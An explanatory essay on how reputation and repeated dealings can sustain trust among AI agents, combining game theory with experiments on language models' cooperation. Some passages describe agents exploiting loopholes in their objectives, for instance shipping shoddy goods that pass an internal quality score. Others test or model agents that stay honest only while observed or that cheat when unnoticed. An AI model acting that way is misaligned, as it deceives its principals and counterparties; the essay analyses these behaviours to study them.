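# Reputation and repeated interaction as a basis for trust among AI agents

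## What does it mean for one AI agent to trust another on its record?

An AI agent is a software system, today usually built around a large language model, that can search, write code, negotiate and pay for things with some autonomy. It mostly acts for a person or an organisation, which economists call its principal. When agents with different principals make a deal, each depends on the other to do its part. Neither can normally inspect the other's internal workings, and suing over a purchase worth a few cents makes no sense. But each can look at the other's record, meaning the visible history of its conduct, and consider whether the other would lose future business by cheating.

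Agents already make deals of this kind. In December 2025 Anthropic let Claude agents trade personal belongings on behalf of 69 of its employees. *Project Deal* (2026) reports that the agents posted listings, haggled in ordinary language and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, with no human approval once the bargaining had begun. The experiment did little to test trust, since the principals were colleagues who met in person to hand over the goods. In June 2026 Mastercard launched a service for payments among agents (PYMNTS, *Mastercard Enables AI Agents to Pay Each Other*, 2026), and later that month the cryptocurrency exchange OKX announced a marketplace where agents hire each other and settle payments on their own (PYMNTS, *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business*, 2026). An agent hiring in such an open market may well face a counterparty that neither it nor its principal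 has ever dealt with.

### Trust as accepting a risk

An agent cooperates, as the term is used here, when it keeps its side of a deal, and defects when it breaks the deal for its own gain. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, imagine two personal assistants whose users want the same holiday accommodation on the same date. One assistant agrees to give way, and the other pays it for doing so. The paid assistant cooperates if it then doesn't book the accommodation, and defects if it keeps the money and books it anyway.

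*Can LLMs Reason About Trust?* (Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues, 2025) uses Castelfranchi and Falcone's account of trust, in which a trustor has a goal, needs a trustee to perform some action to reach it, and believes the trustee is both competent and willing to perform it. *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party because of what one expects of its ability, benevolence and integrity. A narrower definition is enough for deals between agents. One agent trusts another when it accepts the risk that the other will defect when defecting would be to the other's advantage.

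On this definition, a buyer that pays in advance trusts the seller, but it would not need to if it ran a reliable automatic check before paying. How much trust a deal requires therefore depends on how easily the buyer can check the result. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) gives mathematical proofs and formally verified code as examples of work that an agent can hand to anyone, because a machine can check it. Open-ended research is hard to check, so the delegating agent needs either a worker it trusts or expensive oversight.

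Debnath and colleagues distinguish trust, which is one party's own judgement, from reputation, which is the opinion that a group shares. Two buyers can look at the same reputation and decide differently, for instance because one has much more to lose.

### Two games

Game theorists study the temptation to defect with simple models, and two of them cover most deals between agents. In the prisoner's dilemma, both sides can cheat. Suppose two agents agree to swap datasets, and each promises to remove duplicates and fix errors in its own first. Cleaning costs an agent 3, and a clean dataset is worth 5 to the agent that receives it. If both clean their data, each gains 2. If both send junk, each gains nothing. If only one cleans, it loses 3 and its partner gains 5. An agent therefore does better by sending junk whatever its partner does. It gets 5 instead of 2 if the partner cleans, and 0 instead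 of −3 if the partner doesn't. Two agents that care only about this one swap will both send junk and gain nothing, though each could have gained 2.

In the trust game, only one side can cheat, and the other has to move first. For example, a buyer agent pays a supplier agent 5 in advance each week for a cleaned dataset. Cleaning costs the supplier 3, so an honest delivery earns it 2. Junk costs nothing to produce, so sending it earns the full 5. A clean dataset is worth 7 to the buyer, but the buyer finds out what it bought only when it uses the data.

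| What happens in a given week | Supplier earns | Buyer earns |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer pays and the supplier delivers clean data | 2 | 2 |
| The buyer pays and the supplier delivers junk | 5 | −5 |
| The buyer has left and buys nothing | 0 | 0 |

If there is only one week, the supplier sends junk because it gets 5 that way instead of 2. A buyer that can foresee this stays away, because it would get −5 by buying and gets 0 by not buying, so the two miss a trade that would have left both better off.

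If the two trade every week, a supplier that sends junk gains 3 more this week than it would by being honest, but loses 2 in every later week in which the buyer would have come back. Whether the loss outweighs the gain depends on how many such weeks the supplier can expect and how much it cares about them.

### A record informs, and it disciplines

Hu and colleagues describe a reputation mechanism as "both an informational device and a sanctioning institution". It helps a buyer work out what sort of agent it is dealing with, and it gives that agent something to lose. A mechanism can do either without the other, though people tend to conflate the two because in everyday life a good reputation usually does both.

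The economics of reputation has long modelled a seller's type and conduct separately. *Seller Reputation* (Bar-Isaac and Tadelis, 2008) starts with a buyer who may be unable to see the seller's type (hidden information) or conduct (hidden action). For example, a client hiring a consultant may not know how clever the consultant is, and may also be unable to observe how hard the consultant works.

Suppose first that the supplier is a fixed program that cannot send junk on purpose. It cleans English addresses well and garbles Japanese ones. After twenty weeks, the buyer has learned this from the record and can decide what to buy and how much to pay. But the buyer cannot use the record to discipline the supplier, because the program makes no choices that the threat of losing a customer could influence.

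Suppose instead that every supplier is a copy of one agent that everybody understands perfectly. It can clean any dataset, and it sends junk whenever that earns more over time. The buyer learns nothing new about the agent from twenty clean deliveries, because the agent has no hidden trait to discover. The supplier still sends clean data if the buyer would leave after the first bad delivery and losing the buyer would cost the supplier more than 3. Bar-Isaac and Tadelis explain that in this pure hidden-action case, reputation is the buyer's belief about how the seller will behave in equilibrium, a situation in which no party gains by changing only its own plan. A new supplier with no record can have the same incentive to send clean data, because the incentive comes from future business.

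The distinction starts to matter when circumstances change. Suppose the supplier learns that it will shut down after Friday's delivery. It still has its record of twenty clean weeks, but it no longer has anything to lose. That record would be the same whether its principal built it never to send junk or only the fear of losing the buyer kept it honest. In the first case Friday's data will be clean, and in the second it will be junk.

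In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) point out that quite different mechanisms can produce the same cooperative behaviour in AI agents, and they propose experiments to tell these mechanisms apart. For example, a researcher can vary whether an agent's counterparties will find out what it chose, while holding everything else about them fixed. If the agent cooperates only when they will find out, its cooperation was a means to later benefits. Perrault and Wilder tried such experiments on leading models in a simulated setting where agents complete tasks to pay for their own upkeep, and found that different models cooperated for substantively different reasons. They also warn that a new framing of the task, or a new suggested role, can change a model's behaviour dramatically. This makes reputation less informative, because a record that a model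 earned under one set of instructions may be a poor guide to its behaviour under another.

On eBay, reputation seems to have worked more by disciplining human sellers than by sorting good ones from bad. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016) studied what happened there when buyers' reports on sellers became more accurate. If the better reports had worked mainly by exposing bad sellers, more of those sellers should have left the market, but they did not leave faster. Sellers with poor ratings tended to get better ones, though they still trailed the rest. Klein and colleagues conclude that the gain came primarily from less moral hazard, the economists' term for the temptation to shirk when nobody is watching. Software sellers would not necessarily react the same way, because the result depends on sellers who notice a threat to their income and change what they do.

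In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) connect the two functions by treating reputation as capital, an asset valued for the demand it will attract. Their model separates the level of a reputation (how good the ratings are) from its maturity (how much evidence lies behind them). A perfect score from three thousand sales is better evidence than a perfect score from three. It also brings in more business, so its owner has more income to lose.

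### Old partners and strangers

A weekly buyer that leaves a seller after a bad delivery practises direct reciprocity, which means treating a partner according to how that partner treated it. The buyer needs only its own memory to do this, but the practice gives the seller a reason to deliver well only if the two expect to meet again.

Often two agents will not deal with each other again. *The Digitization of Word of Mouth* (Dellarocas, 2003) cites a five-month sample of eBay trades in which 89% of buyer-seller pairs dealt with each other exactly once. eBay backed none of these trades with a formal contractual guarantee, but it published each trader's ratings, so a seller who cheated a one-time customer could expect to lose business from other customers. Treating a partner according to how it treated others is called indirect reciprocity. In the dataset example, a second buyer that has never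 used the supplier reads the first buyer's complaint and stays away. A single delivery of junk can then cost the supplier 2 a week from every buyer that reads the complaint.

The second buyer takes on a new risk in exchange, because it relies on somebody else's report. That report may be false, or the earlier buyer may not have left one. Buyers in the eBay sample left feedback only 52.1% of the time. A victim may also not notice anything worth reporting. In some versions of Anthropic's office market, a weaker model represented some of the employees and got them measurably worse prices. Yet participants rated the two models' deals almost equally fair, with averages of 4.06 for the weaker model and 4.05 for the stronger one on a seven-point scale where 4 was even-handed.

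Infrastructure for indirect reciprocity among AI agents already exists. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examines ERC-8004, a standard from the Ethereum blockchain community. The standard's public registries store agents' identities and feedback about them, and readers form their own overall judgement from the entries.

### What is unusual about AI agents

A human trader has one body and one memory, and cannot easily shed a legal name. Hu and colleagues list the ways a language-model agent differs. Its operator can replace any of its parts (the model, instructions, tools or memory store). New instructions can give it a new persona. Its memory is detachable, and copying it takes almost no effort.

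These properties can damage either function of a record. If the supplier's operator switches to a cheaper model in week 21, the supplier keeps its name and its twenty clean weeks, but that record describes software that no longer runs. If the operator sends junk and then reopens under a new name, the record of the old agent is accurate, but the operator escapes punishment. Perrault and Wilder point out that an agent that others can copy and branch may have no single future self, and repeated dealings will do less to keep it honest if it doesn't care about the reputation of whatever continues from it. According to *Agentifying Agentic AI* (2025), most agentic systems also carry nothing over from one interaction to the next. A buyer built that way cannot drop a supplier for cheating it last week unless someone keeps the history for it.

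Hu and colleagues conclude that reputation is structurally the wrong tool for such agents, in part because a language model does not experience a damaged reputation as a loss. This seems too strong when the agent acts for an identifiable principal. The data company that runs the supplier loses its 2 a week whether or not the software registers the loss, and the company can rewrite the software's instructions. Retailers, banks and insurers also have reputations to protect, and *Trust Issues Could Make or Break Agentic Commerce* (Stewart Gloster, Dhamani and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging form of commerce in which their agents deal with shoppers' agents.

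Having a principal does not make an agent's record easy to interpret, though. Economists call it the principal-agent problem when an agent's motives differ from those of the party it serves. Tomašev and colleagues note an AI version, in which a system exploits loopholes in the objective its designers set. An honest company's supplier agent can therefore ship shoddy goods because they pass the company's internal quality score. If the company loses customers, it has a reason to look for the fault, but it may not find it.

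Gatta and colleagues focus on the harder case, where nothing ties the agent's name to an accountable person or firm. The buyer then has little to rely on except the record, and whoever controls the supplier can take the 5, abandon the name and start again under a new one.

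## When does the prospect of future dealings make honesty pay?

We assume for now that the supplier keeps one name and its buyer remembers every delivery. Sending junk would gain the supplier an extra 3 now but lose it 2 a week afterwards. To compare the two, the supplier has to work out what the later weeks are worth today.

### The honesty condition

Game theorists use a continuation factor, δ, for the weight between 0 and 1 that the supplier gives to next week's profit relative to this week's. It combines the chance of another deal with the supplier's patience. A perfectly patient supplier that expects its buyer to return with probability 0.9 has a δ of 0.9. One number can cover both because, as Jehiel and Samuelson (2011) note in *Reputation with Analogical Reasoning*, a game that may stop after any round is formally equivalent to an endless game whose players discount later payoffs.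 For agents that trade weekly, or every minute, patience hardly matters. At 5% annual interest, waiting a week reduces a payment's value by only about 0.1%, so nearly all of δ comes from the chance of another deal.

Next week's profit counts for δ times its face value, the following week's for δ², and so on. A supplier that loses its buyer for good therefore loses

2δ + 2δ² + 2δ³ + … = 2 × δ/(1−δ).

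This is its reputation value, the future profit that would go if its good name went. At δ = 0.9 the fraction δ/(1−δ) is 9, so the reputation value is 18, far more than the 3 that the supplier could gain by cheating. In general, honesty pays when

extra gain from one defection ≤ δ/(1−δ) × profit lost per round.

In the example, δ/(1−δ) must be at least 1.5, so δ must be at least 0.6. A perfectly patient supplier must therefore expect at least one and a half more weeks of business on average. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *A Folk Theorem for Discounted Repeated Games*, write the threshold as M/(M+m), where M is the largest gain from deviating and m is the smallest loss per later round, which here gives 3/(3+2) = 0.6. Cabral (2005), in *The Economics of Trust and Reputation*, uses a model in which δ must exceed the share of the price that the seller spends on doing the job properly. The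 supplier spends 3 out of 5, so the threshold is again 0.6.

An honest seller therefore needs a decent margin. If the supplier charged 3.10 instead of 5, honest work would earn it 0.10 a week, and at δ = 0.9 its reputation would be worth only 0.90. It would cheat, because not cleaning the data would still save it 3. The lowest price at which honesty pays is 3/δ, or about 3.33. Rasmusen (2005), in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, describes a model by Klein and Leffler in which buyers understand this and avoid any firm that charges less than the quality-guaranteeing price. A buyer agent told to find the cheapest clean data might instead pick the suppliers with the least reason to deliver it.

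The condition also has to hold in the week when cheating is most tempting, not just on average. Suppose cleaning costs the supplier 2 in easy weeks and 4 in hard ones, with equal probability. Its average profit is still 2, but it can save 4 by sending junk in a hard week, so the threshold for δ rises from 0.6 to 0.67. Cabral finds the same effect in lending, where borrowers are harder to trust when business is bad, and shows that a lender can respond by lending less in such periods. A buyer could likewise place smaller orders in hard weeks, but even a long relationship cannot protect the buyer if the supplier can gain more by cheating once than its reputation is worth.

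### When junk goes unnoticed

So far the buyer has always noticed junk. Let q be the probability that it does, and assume that junk it misses never comes to light. The supplier now risks its future business only with probability q, so the condition becomes

extra gain ≤ q × δ/(1−δ) × profit lost per round.

If a buyer tests one delivery in five, chosen at random, q is 0.2. At δ = 0.9 the supplier's reputation is still worth 18, but the supplier loses only 3.6 in expectation by sending junk once, barely more than the 3 it gains. The threshold for δ rises to about 0.88, so a δ of 0.85 is no longer enough to keep the supplier honest, as it was when the buyer noticed everything. Cheating every week until caught is still worse for the supplier than permanent honesty, since at δ = 0.9 it is worth about 17.9 and honesty is worth 20.

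The longer the relationship, the less the buyer has to test. At δ = 0.9 it can test as few as one delivery in six, while at δ = 0.6 it has to test them all. In Lukyanov (2025), *Mutual Reputation and Trust in a Repeated Sender–Receiver Game*, one party sends messages and the other chooses whether to inspect them, learning of a deception only if it does. Lukyanov proves that an equilibrium exists in which a cutoff governs inspection, and that the equilibrium's cutoffs stay the same if a detected lie leads to a temporary punishment instead of the end of the relationship.

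### Grim trigger and tit-for-tat

The buyer in these calculations uses a strategy that game theorists call grim trigger, which means it cooperates until the first defection and never cooperates again. In the dataset swap, where both sides can cheat, two agents that play grim trigger clean their data every week until one of them sends junk, and after that both send junk. The gain from cheating is again 3 and the later loss is 2 a week, so the threshold is still 0.6.

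Tit-for-tat is a milder strategy, in which an agent cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. If the partner cheats once and then goes back to tit-for-tat, the two take turns cheating each other, and the partner earns 5 one week and −3 the next. With these payoffs, that is also worse for the partner than steady cooperation whenever δ is above 0.6.

Rasmusen points out, though, that under tit-for-tat the victim of a first defection would often do better to ignore it than to retaliate. At δ = 0.9, the victim in the dataset swap can expect 20 if it ignores the defection and cooperation resumes, but only about 12 if it retaliates and starts the alternating defections. A partner that can work this out may doubt the threat of retaliation. Grim trigger avoids the problem because once both agents expect junk for ever, sending junk is each one's best response.

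Tit-for-tat became famous through computer tournaments run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, in which programs played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another. Tit-for-tat can never outscore its partner in a single match, but it won because it got good results with many different partners. In *How to Promote Cooperation*, Axelrod concludes from the tournaments and the accompanying mathematics that reciprocity can emerge and remain stable among egoists if the "shadow of the future", the influence of expected later dealings on what an agent does now, is long enough.

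### Why repetition doesn't guarantee trust

A δ above 0.6 makes trust between the supplier and buyer possible but doesn't guarantee it. If the buyer expects junk every week, it stays away. If the supplier expects the buyer to stay away whatever happens, it has no future business to protect, so it would send junk if the buyer ever ordered. Neither gains by changing its plan alone, so permanent distrust is also an equilibrium at any δ. Cabral calls this kind of trust a bootstrap mechanism because it rests on what the parties expect of each other.

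There are many equilibria between these extremes. The general result is the folk theorem, and Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) prove a strong version of it in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*. If two players are patient enough, any feasible division of payoffs can arise in equilibrium, provided each player gets more than it could secure against an opponent trying to minimize its payoff. With three or more players, the theorem also requires a condition that makes it possible to reward those who carry out a punishment.

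In the dataset swap, each agent can always secure 0 by sending junk. Suppose one agent cleans its data every week and the other cleans only three weeks in four. The diligent agent averages 0.75 a week and the lazy one 2.75. Both figures are above 0, so two patient agents could settle into this arrangement if each expected to do worse by leaving it. The theorem therefore covers fair cooperation, lopsided cooperation and (as a separate, trivial case) no cooperation at all. Rasmusen concludes that showing some behaviour is an equilibrium of an endlessly repeated game means little, because almost any behaviour is. An analyst also has to explain why the players would end up in that equilibrium rather than another.

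### A known last round

All this depends on there always being some chance of another round. If the supplier and buyer both know their contract ends after week 20, the supplier has no future business to lose in that week, so it will send junk, and the buyer won't buy. Since there will be no sale in week 20 however the supplier behaves in week 19, it would send junk in week 19 too, and the buyer won't buy then either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier week, back to the first. Game theorists call this backward induction, and it implies that the two never trade, even if δ is as high as 1 until the last week.

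The economist Reinhard Selten found the same result troubling in his chain-store paradox. A chain has branches in 20 towns, and a rival in each town decides in turn whether to open a competing shop. A price war costs the chain more than sharing the market does. The chain won't fight the twentieth rival, since nobody is left to scare off, so it gains nothing by fighting the nineteenth, and so on back to the first. Yet one might expect it to fight the first rival to scare off the other 19.

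An uncertain end date does not help sustain honesty if everyone knows the latest possible date. Rasmusen contrasts a game that will end at some unknown time before a deadline with one that has a constant chance of ending after each round. In the first, the time that could remain shrinks to nothing as the deadline approaches, and honesty unravels backward from the deadline. In the second, the expected time remaining is the same in week 500 as in week 1. The unravelling therefore applies to a supplier whose operator has publicly announced a shutdown date, but not to one that has the same chance of closing every week.

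Backward induction also needs a great deal of shared knowledge. Each side must know which round is last, know that the other knows it, and so on without end. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that a very small departure from this shared knowledge is enough to make cooperation possible in a finite game. Nachbar (1989), in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, traces the success of cooperation in Axelrod's best-known simulation to the simulation's limited set of strategies. In new simulations where strategies competed over time under the incentives of the finite game, more exploitative strategies eventually eliminated cooperation, though partial cooperation could flourish for a long time first.

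### How a small doubt restores good conduct

In 1982 David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson proposed a different solution, which keeps the known last round but drops the assumption that each player knows for certain what kind of player the other is.

In the dataset example, suppose the supplier sells to a different buyer each week for exactly 20 weeks, and every buyer can see all the earlier deliveries. The buyers think there is a 10% chance that the supplier's principal built it never to send junk, and a 90% chance that it is an opportunist that maximises its total earnings. A buyer gains 2 from clean data and loses 5 from junk, so it buys only if it thinks the chance of clean data is at least 5/7 (about 71%).

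An opportunist will certainly send junk in week 20, so the last buyer has to be 71% (5/7) sure that the supplier is honest by design. In week 19, an opportunist could send junk, earn 5 and expose itself, or it could send clean data, earn 2 and keep the chance to sell junk for 5 the week after. Because even an opportunist might send clean data in week 19, that week's buyer needs to be only 51% sure (5/7 × 5/7) that the supplier is honest by design. Each earlier week multiplies the required belief by 5/7 again, and with seven weeks to go it is 9.5%.

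The buyers' initial 10% is above that threshold. They buy in each of the first 14 weeks, and even an opportunist sends clean data in the first 13. From week 14 an opportunist may send bad data, and from week 15 buyers sometimes stay away. If the contract ran for 200 weeks, the risk of bad data would still start only in the last seven. The 13 clean deliveries matter because a single bad one would have exposed the supplier as an opportunist. They don't make the buyers any more confident that the supplier is honest by design, because an opportunist would have made them too.

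In *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) apply this reasoning to the chain store. In their example, rivals think there is a 10% chance that the chain benefits from fighting, and each would gain as much by entering if the chain gives way as it would lose in a price war. The rivals then stay out of every market except possibly the last three.

*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) covers the case where both sides can cheat. One player thinks there is a small chance that the other can only play tit-for-tat. If the other player ever answers cooperation with a defection, it reveals that it is not limited to tit-for-tat, and both defect from then on. It therefore does better by imitating tit-for-tat until near the end. Kreps and colleagues prove that the number of rounds in which either player defects has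 an upper limit that does not depend on the length of the game. With the payoffs of the dataset swap and a 10% chance that the other player can only play tit-for-tat, their formula confines defection to roughly the last 110 rounds, at least in equilibria that no other equilibrium improves on for both players. They say the limit is loose, so cooperation may well last longer, but the limit does not guarantee any cooperation in a 20-week contract.

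Kreps and colleagues describe a case in which cooperation can survive even though one player knows that the other is an opportunist, because the opportunist isn't sure that its partner knows. The opportunist keeps cooperating in the hope that its partner is fooled, and the partner pretends to be fooled because it gains more that way than by exposing the act. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the 1982 model on human subjects in the laboratory and found that it predicted their play well.

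The model's main weakness is that its results depend heavily on what the doubt is about. Fudenberg and Maskin show that by choosing a suitable "irrational" type, however small its probability, a theorist can recover every outcome that the folk theorem allows. Cabral gives a case in which doubt fails to sustain good conduct. Suppose buyers worry that a seller can only produce bad goods. One good product proves that the seller is competent, but buyers then know that they face a self-interested seller with a known last round, so they expect no effort and pay nothing. The seller therefore has no reason to make the effort in the first place. Doubt sustains good conduct when buyers think the seller might be honest whatever the circumstances. It is at least reasonable to hope for this in AI agents, since a principal can try to build one that way.

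Whether honesty pays also depends on how closely the buyers read the record. Jehiel and Samuelson study buyers who look only at how often a seller has behaved well overall and ignore the pattern over time. A patient seller can exploit this by keeping its average just good enough. In the dataset example, the buyers break even when five deliveries in seven are clean, so the supplier could send junk about two weeks in seven and earn close to 2.9 a week instead of 2.

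### Mistakes and forgiveness

Honest suppliers also make mistakes. Suppose one honest delivery in ten arrives corrupted and the buyer can't tell it from junk. If the buyer plays grim trigger, it will leave an honest supplier after ten deliveries on average. At δ = 0.9, the relationship is worth about 10.5 to the supplier, compared with 20 if no deliveries were corrupted.

Cabral's remedy is a limited boycott, in which the buyer stays away for a set number of weeks after a bad delivery and then comes back. In the example, the supplier would still gain by cheating if the boycott lasted two weeks. A three-week boycott is enough to keep it honest and raises the value of the relationship to about 16. A longer one would also deter cheating but would waste more weeks of good trade. Cabral adds that a similar effect is possible if only some of a seller's customers leave after a bad product.

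If the boycott works, the supplier never cheats, so the buyer knows that every bad delivery is an accident. The buyer must still punish the innocent supplier by staying away for three weeks, because a supplier that expected to be let off would start sending junk.

Tit-for-tat handles accidents badly in the dataset swap. After one corrupted file, the partner retaliates, the first agent retaliates in turn, and the two alternate between cheating and being cheated until another accident happens to break the pattern. Under a more lenient rule, tit-for-two-tats, an agent ignores isolated accidents and retaliates only after two defections in a row. But a partner that knows the agent follows this rule can send junk every other week and average 3.5 instead of 2.

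In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had 384 volunteers play repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Each game had a 7/8 chance of continuing after every round, and in the main treatments a player's chosen move had a 1/8 chance of being reversed. Players could see their partner's actual move but not the intended one. They cooperated 49–61% of the time when the payoffs allowed a cooperative equilibrium, and 32% when they did not.

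Players in games with errors were much slower to retaliate than players in comparable games without them. In treatments where cooperation was an equilibrium, they cooperated in 63–77% of the rounds right after a partner's first defection, compared with 13–42% in the error-free games. The highest-earning strategies in those treatments were lenient, and many also returned to cooperation after a punishment. Still, a substantial number of people defected every time, even where it paid badly. FORRT's atlas of replication attempts lists one successful replication of *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*.

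Researchers disagree about exactly which strategies the volunteers used. In *It's Payback Time*, Bigoni, Casari and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that a strategy they call Payback accounts for most of the support that earlier analysis had given to tit-for-tat. Payback resembles tit-for-tat but, unlike it, can be part of an equilibrium in these games.

Much of the damage from accidents occurs because the other party can't tell whether they were accidents. Rand and Fudenberg ran a version of the experiment in which players could see what their partner had meant to do. Cooperation rose to about the level of games without errors, and most players responded only to their partner's intention. If a supplier could prove to its buyer that a file was clean when it left the server, both might avoid a three-week boycott.

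## Do language-model agents cooperate more when they expect to meet again?

The honesty condition describes an agent that weighs what it could gain by cheating now against the business it would lose later. Developers train language models mostly on human writing and don't build in that calculation, so it takes an experiment to find out whether the models respond to the chance of another deal. Researchers usually have models play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, tell them how likely another round is, and count how often they cooperate.

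The results differ a lot between models. Some cooperate less when they expect few further meetings, as the theory predicts. Others hardly react, and at least one cooperated more.

### Changing the chance of another round

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models: Evidence from Evolutionary Game Theory*, ran tournaments among 24 players: two copies each of ten fixed strategies (including tit-for-tat and grim trigger), a Google model and an OpenAI model. Every player met every other. In each round, two players earned 3 points each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected, while a lone defector earned 5 and its partner got nothing. After each round the match ended with a fixed probability. The prompt stated this probability and the goal of maximising the total score. Each tournament had five phases, and strategies that scored well gained copies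 in the next phase at the expense of those that scored badly.

With these payoffs, a defector gains 2 at once and can lose 2 in every later round, so honesty can pay only if δ is at least 0.5. It can therefore pay when the chance of the match ending is 10% or 25%, but not when it is 75%. The models cooperated this often:

| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
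|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 63% | 81% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 47% | 80% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | not tested | not tested | 2% | 96% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash did roughly what the theory predicts. GPT-4o mini did the opposite, and it never defected first when the game had a 75% chance of ending. In one explanation of its move, it mentioned that chance but chose to cooperate because this might build trust if the game went on. GPT-4o mini's copies had died out by the third phase, while Gemini's grew from 2 to 16. The other eight survivors played a version of tit-for-tat that opens with a defection.

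Gemini's written explanations suggest that it used the stated probability. In the 25% tournament, it cooperated in 62.5% of the sampled moves where the explanation mentioned how long the game might last, and in 82% of those where it didn't. This is only a correlation, and a model's explanation may not describe what produced its move.

Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, and the mix of opponents changed as strategies died out, so the small differences in the table mean little. The drop in Gemini's cooperation at 75% is harder to dismiss. After both sides cooperated in a round, Gemini cooperated again 98% of the time in the 25% tournament and never in the 75% one.

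*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) compared six models with human volunteers from an earlier experiment. In some games the players knew the chance of another round, and in others they knew the exact number of rounds, set to match the average in the random-length games. With these payoffs, the threshold for δ was about 0.54.

| What the players knew | Humans cooperated | Models cooperated |
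|---|---|---|
| No chance of another round | 9% | 33% |
| 50% chance of another round | 27% | 38% |
| 75% chance of another round | 38% | 38% |
| Exactly 1 round | 10% | 16% |
| Exactly 2 rounds | 10% | 21% |
| Exactly 4 rounds | 21% | 24% |

People cooperated about four times as often when the chance of another round was 75% as when it was zero, while the models' average barely changed. The models also responded differently to two descriptions of the same game, cooperating twice as often when the prompt gave the chance of another round as zero than when it announced exactly one round. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated 100% of the time with the first wording and 37.5% of the time with the second. Zheng and colleagues suggest that models may react to the mere presence of language about the future.

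The models behind this average also behaved very differently. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which both reason at length before answering, cooperated at most 9% of the time in any condition. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated at least 98% of the time in every condition where the prompt gave a chance of continuation. The samples are small, with only 32 choices per model in the one-round games.

*Interactive Benchmarks* (Yue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a tournament with more recent models: Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini, Kimi K2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Max. Players got 2 each for mutual cooperation and nothing for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 3 and its partner lost 1. The models averaged between 1.65 and 1.87 a round, which with these payoffs is possible only if players cooperated in more than 80% of their moves. Only Qwen3 Max and GPT-5 mini scored better than both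 grim trigger and tit-for-tat.

Yue and colleagues also varied δ from 0.70 to 0.95. Cooperation and payoffs peaked for most models at around 0.925, where games average about 13 rounds. Beyond that, longer games helped some models and hurt others. This is consistent with the theory, because the threshold for cooperation in this game is only one third. Cooperation was therefore possible at every δ tested, but so was permanent mutual defection. Two sample matches between Gemini and DeepSeek, both 12 rounds long at δ = 0.8, show each outcome. In the first, the models cooperated throughout and earned 24 each. In the second, they soon settled into mutual defection and finished with 1 and 5.

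### Do models defect near a known end?

If everyone knows which round is last, backward induction implies defection from the start. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large in a public goods game that the agents knew would last ten rounds. In each round, three copies of a model each chose whether to put 10 into a common pool. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9 and divided it equally among the three. Even with the highest multiplier, an agent got back only 9.67 of the 10 it put in, so it always earned more in that round by keeping the money.

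Cooperation began at roughly 40–60% and declined over the ten rounds, rather than dropping suddenly in the last one. By the end, the agents had mostly stopped contributing. They may have done so because the end was approaching or because others had stopped. Separating these explanations would require running the same game with the end hidden.

Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, hid the end from players in a prisoner's dilemma that always lasted 15 rounds. Cooperation stayed between 89% and 95% through the last round. That fits the idea that agents cooperate less when they know when the game will end, but these players could also message each other, and the game and the models differed from those of Huynh and colleagues.

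Zheng's experiment offers a closer comparison because it used two games with the same average length. One had a 75% chance of another round after each round, and the other had a known length of four rounds. Models cooperated 38% of the time in the first and 24% in the second. But the gap was similar between the two descriptions of the one-round game, even though the end was equally certain in both. The wording alone could therefore explain the difference, and the evidence that models reason backward from a known end is weak.

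### Memory and forgiveness

Repeated interaction can keep an agent honest only if its partner remembers what the agent did. Early experiments suggested that models might be too unforgiving. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) paired GPT-4 with a player that defected once and then cooperated in every remaining round of a ten-round game. GPT-4 never cooperated again after the defection. When the researchers told GPT-4 that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it returned to cooperation in round 3. Later models vary widely in how readily they forgive. In a tournament that Payne and Alloui-Cros ran mostly among language models, Claude 3 Haiku cooperated 63% of the time right after a partner had exploited it, compared with 47% for GPT-4o mini and 9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

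Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, varied how many previous rounds an agent could see, from none to 80. Seven models played against copies of themselves in four games for up to 500 rounds, with a stated 99% chance of another round each time.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the models cooperated between 3% and 82% of the time with no history. With one remembered round, all seven cooperated at least 99% of the time, as one would expect from direct reciprocity.

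In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, agents cooperated less when they could see more past rounds. In the trust game, Gemma 3 12B cooperated 51% of the time when it could see two rounds and under 10% when it could see 80. GPT-OSS-120B's cooperation fell from 75% to 4% in the public goods game. Cooperation held up much better in the prisoner's dilemma, where only two models declined, GPT-OSS-20B from 92% to 21% and Mistral 7B from 97% to 85%. The other five stayed at or very near 100%.

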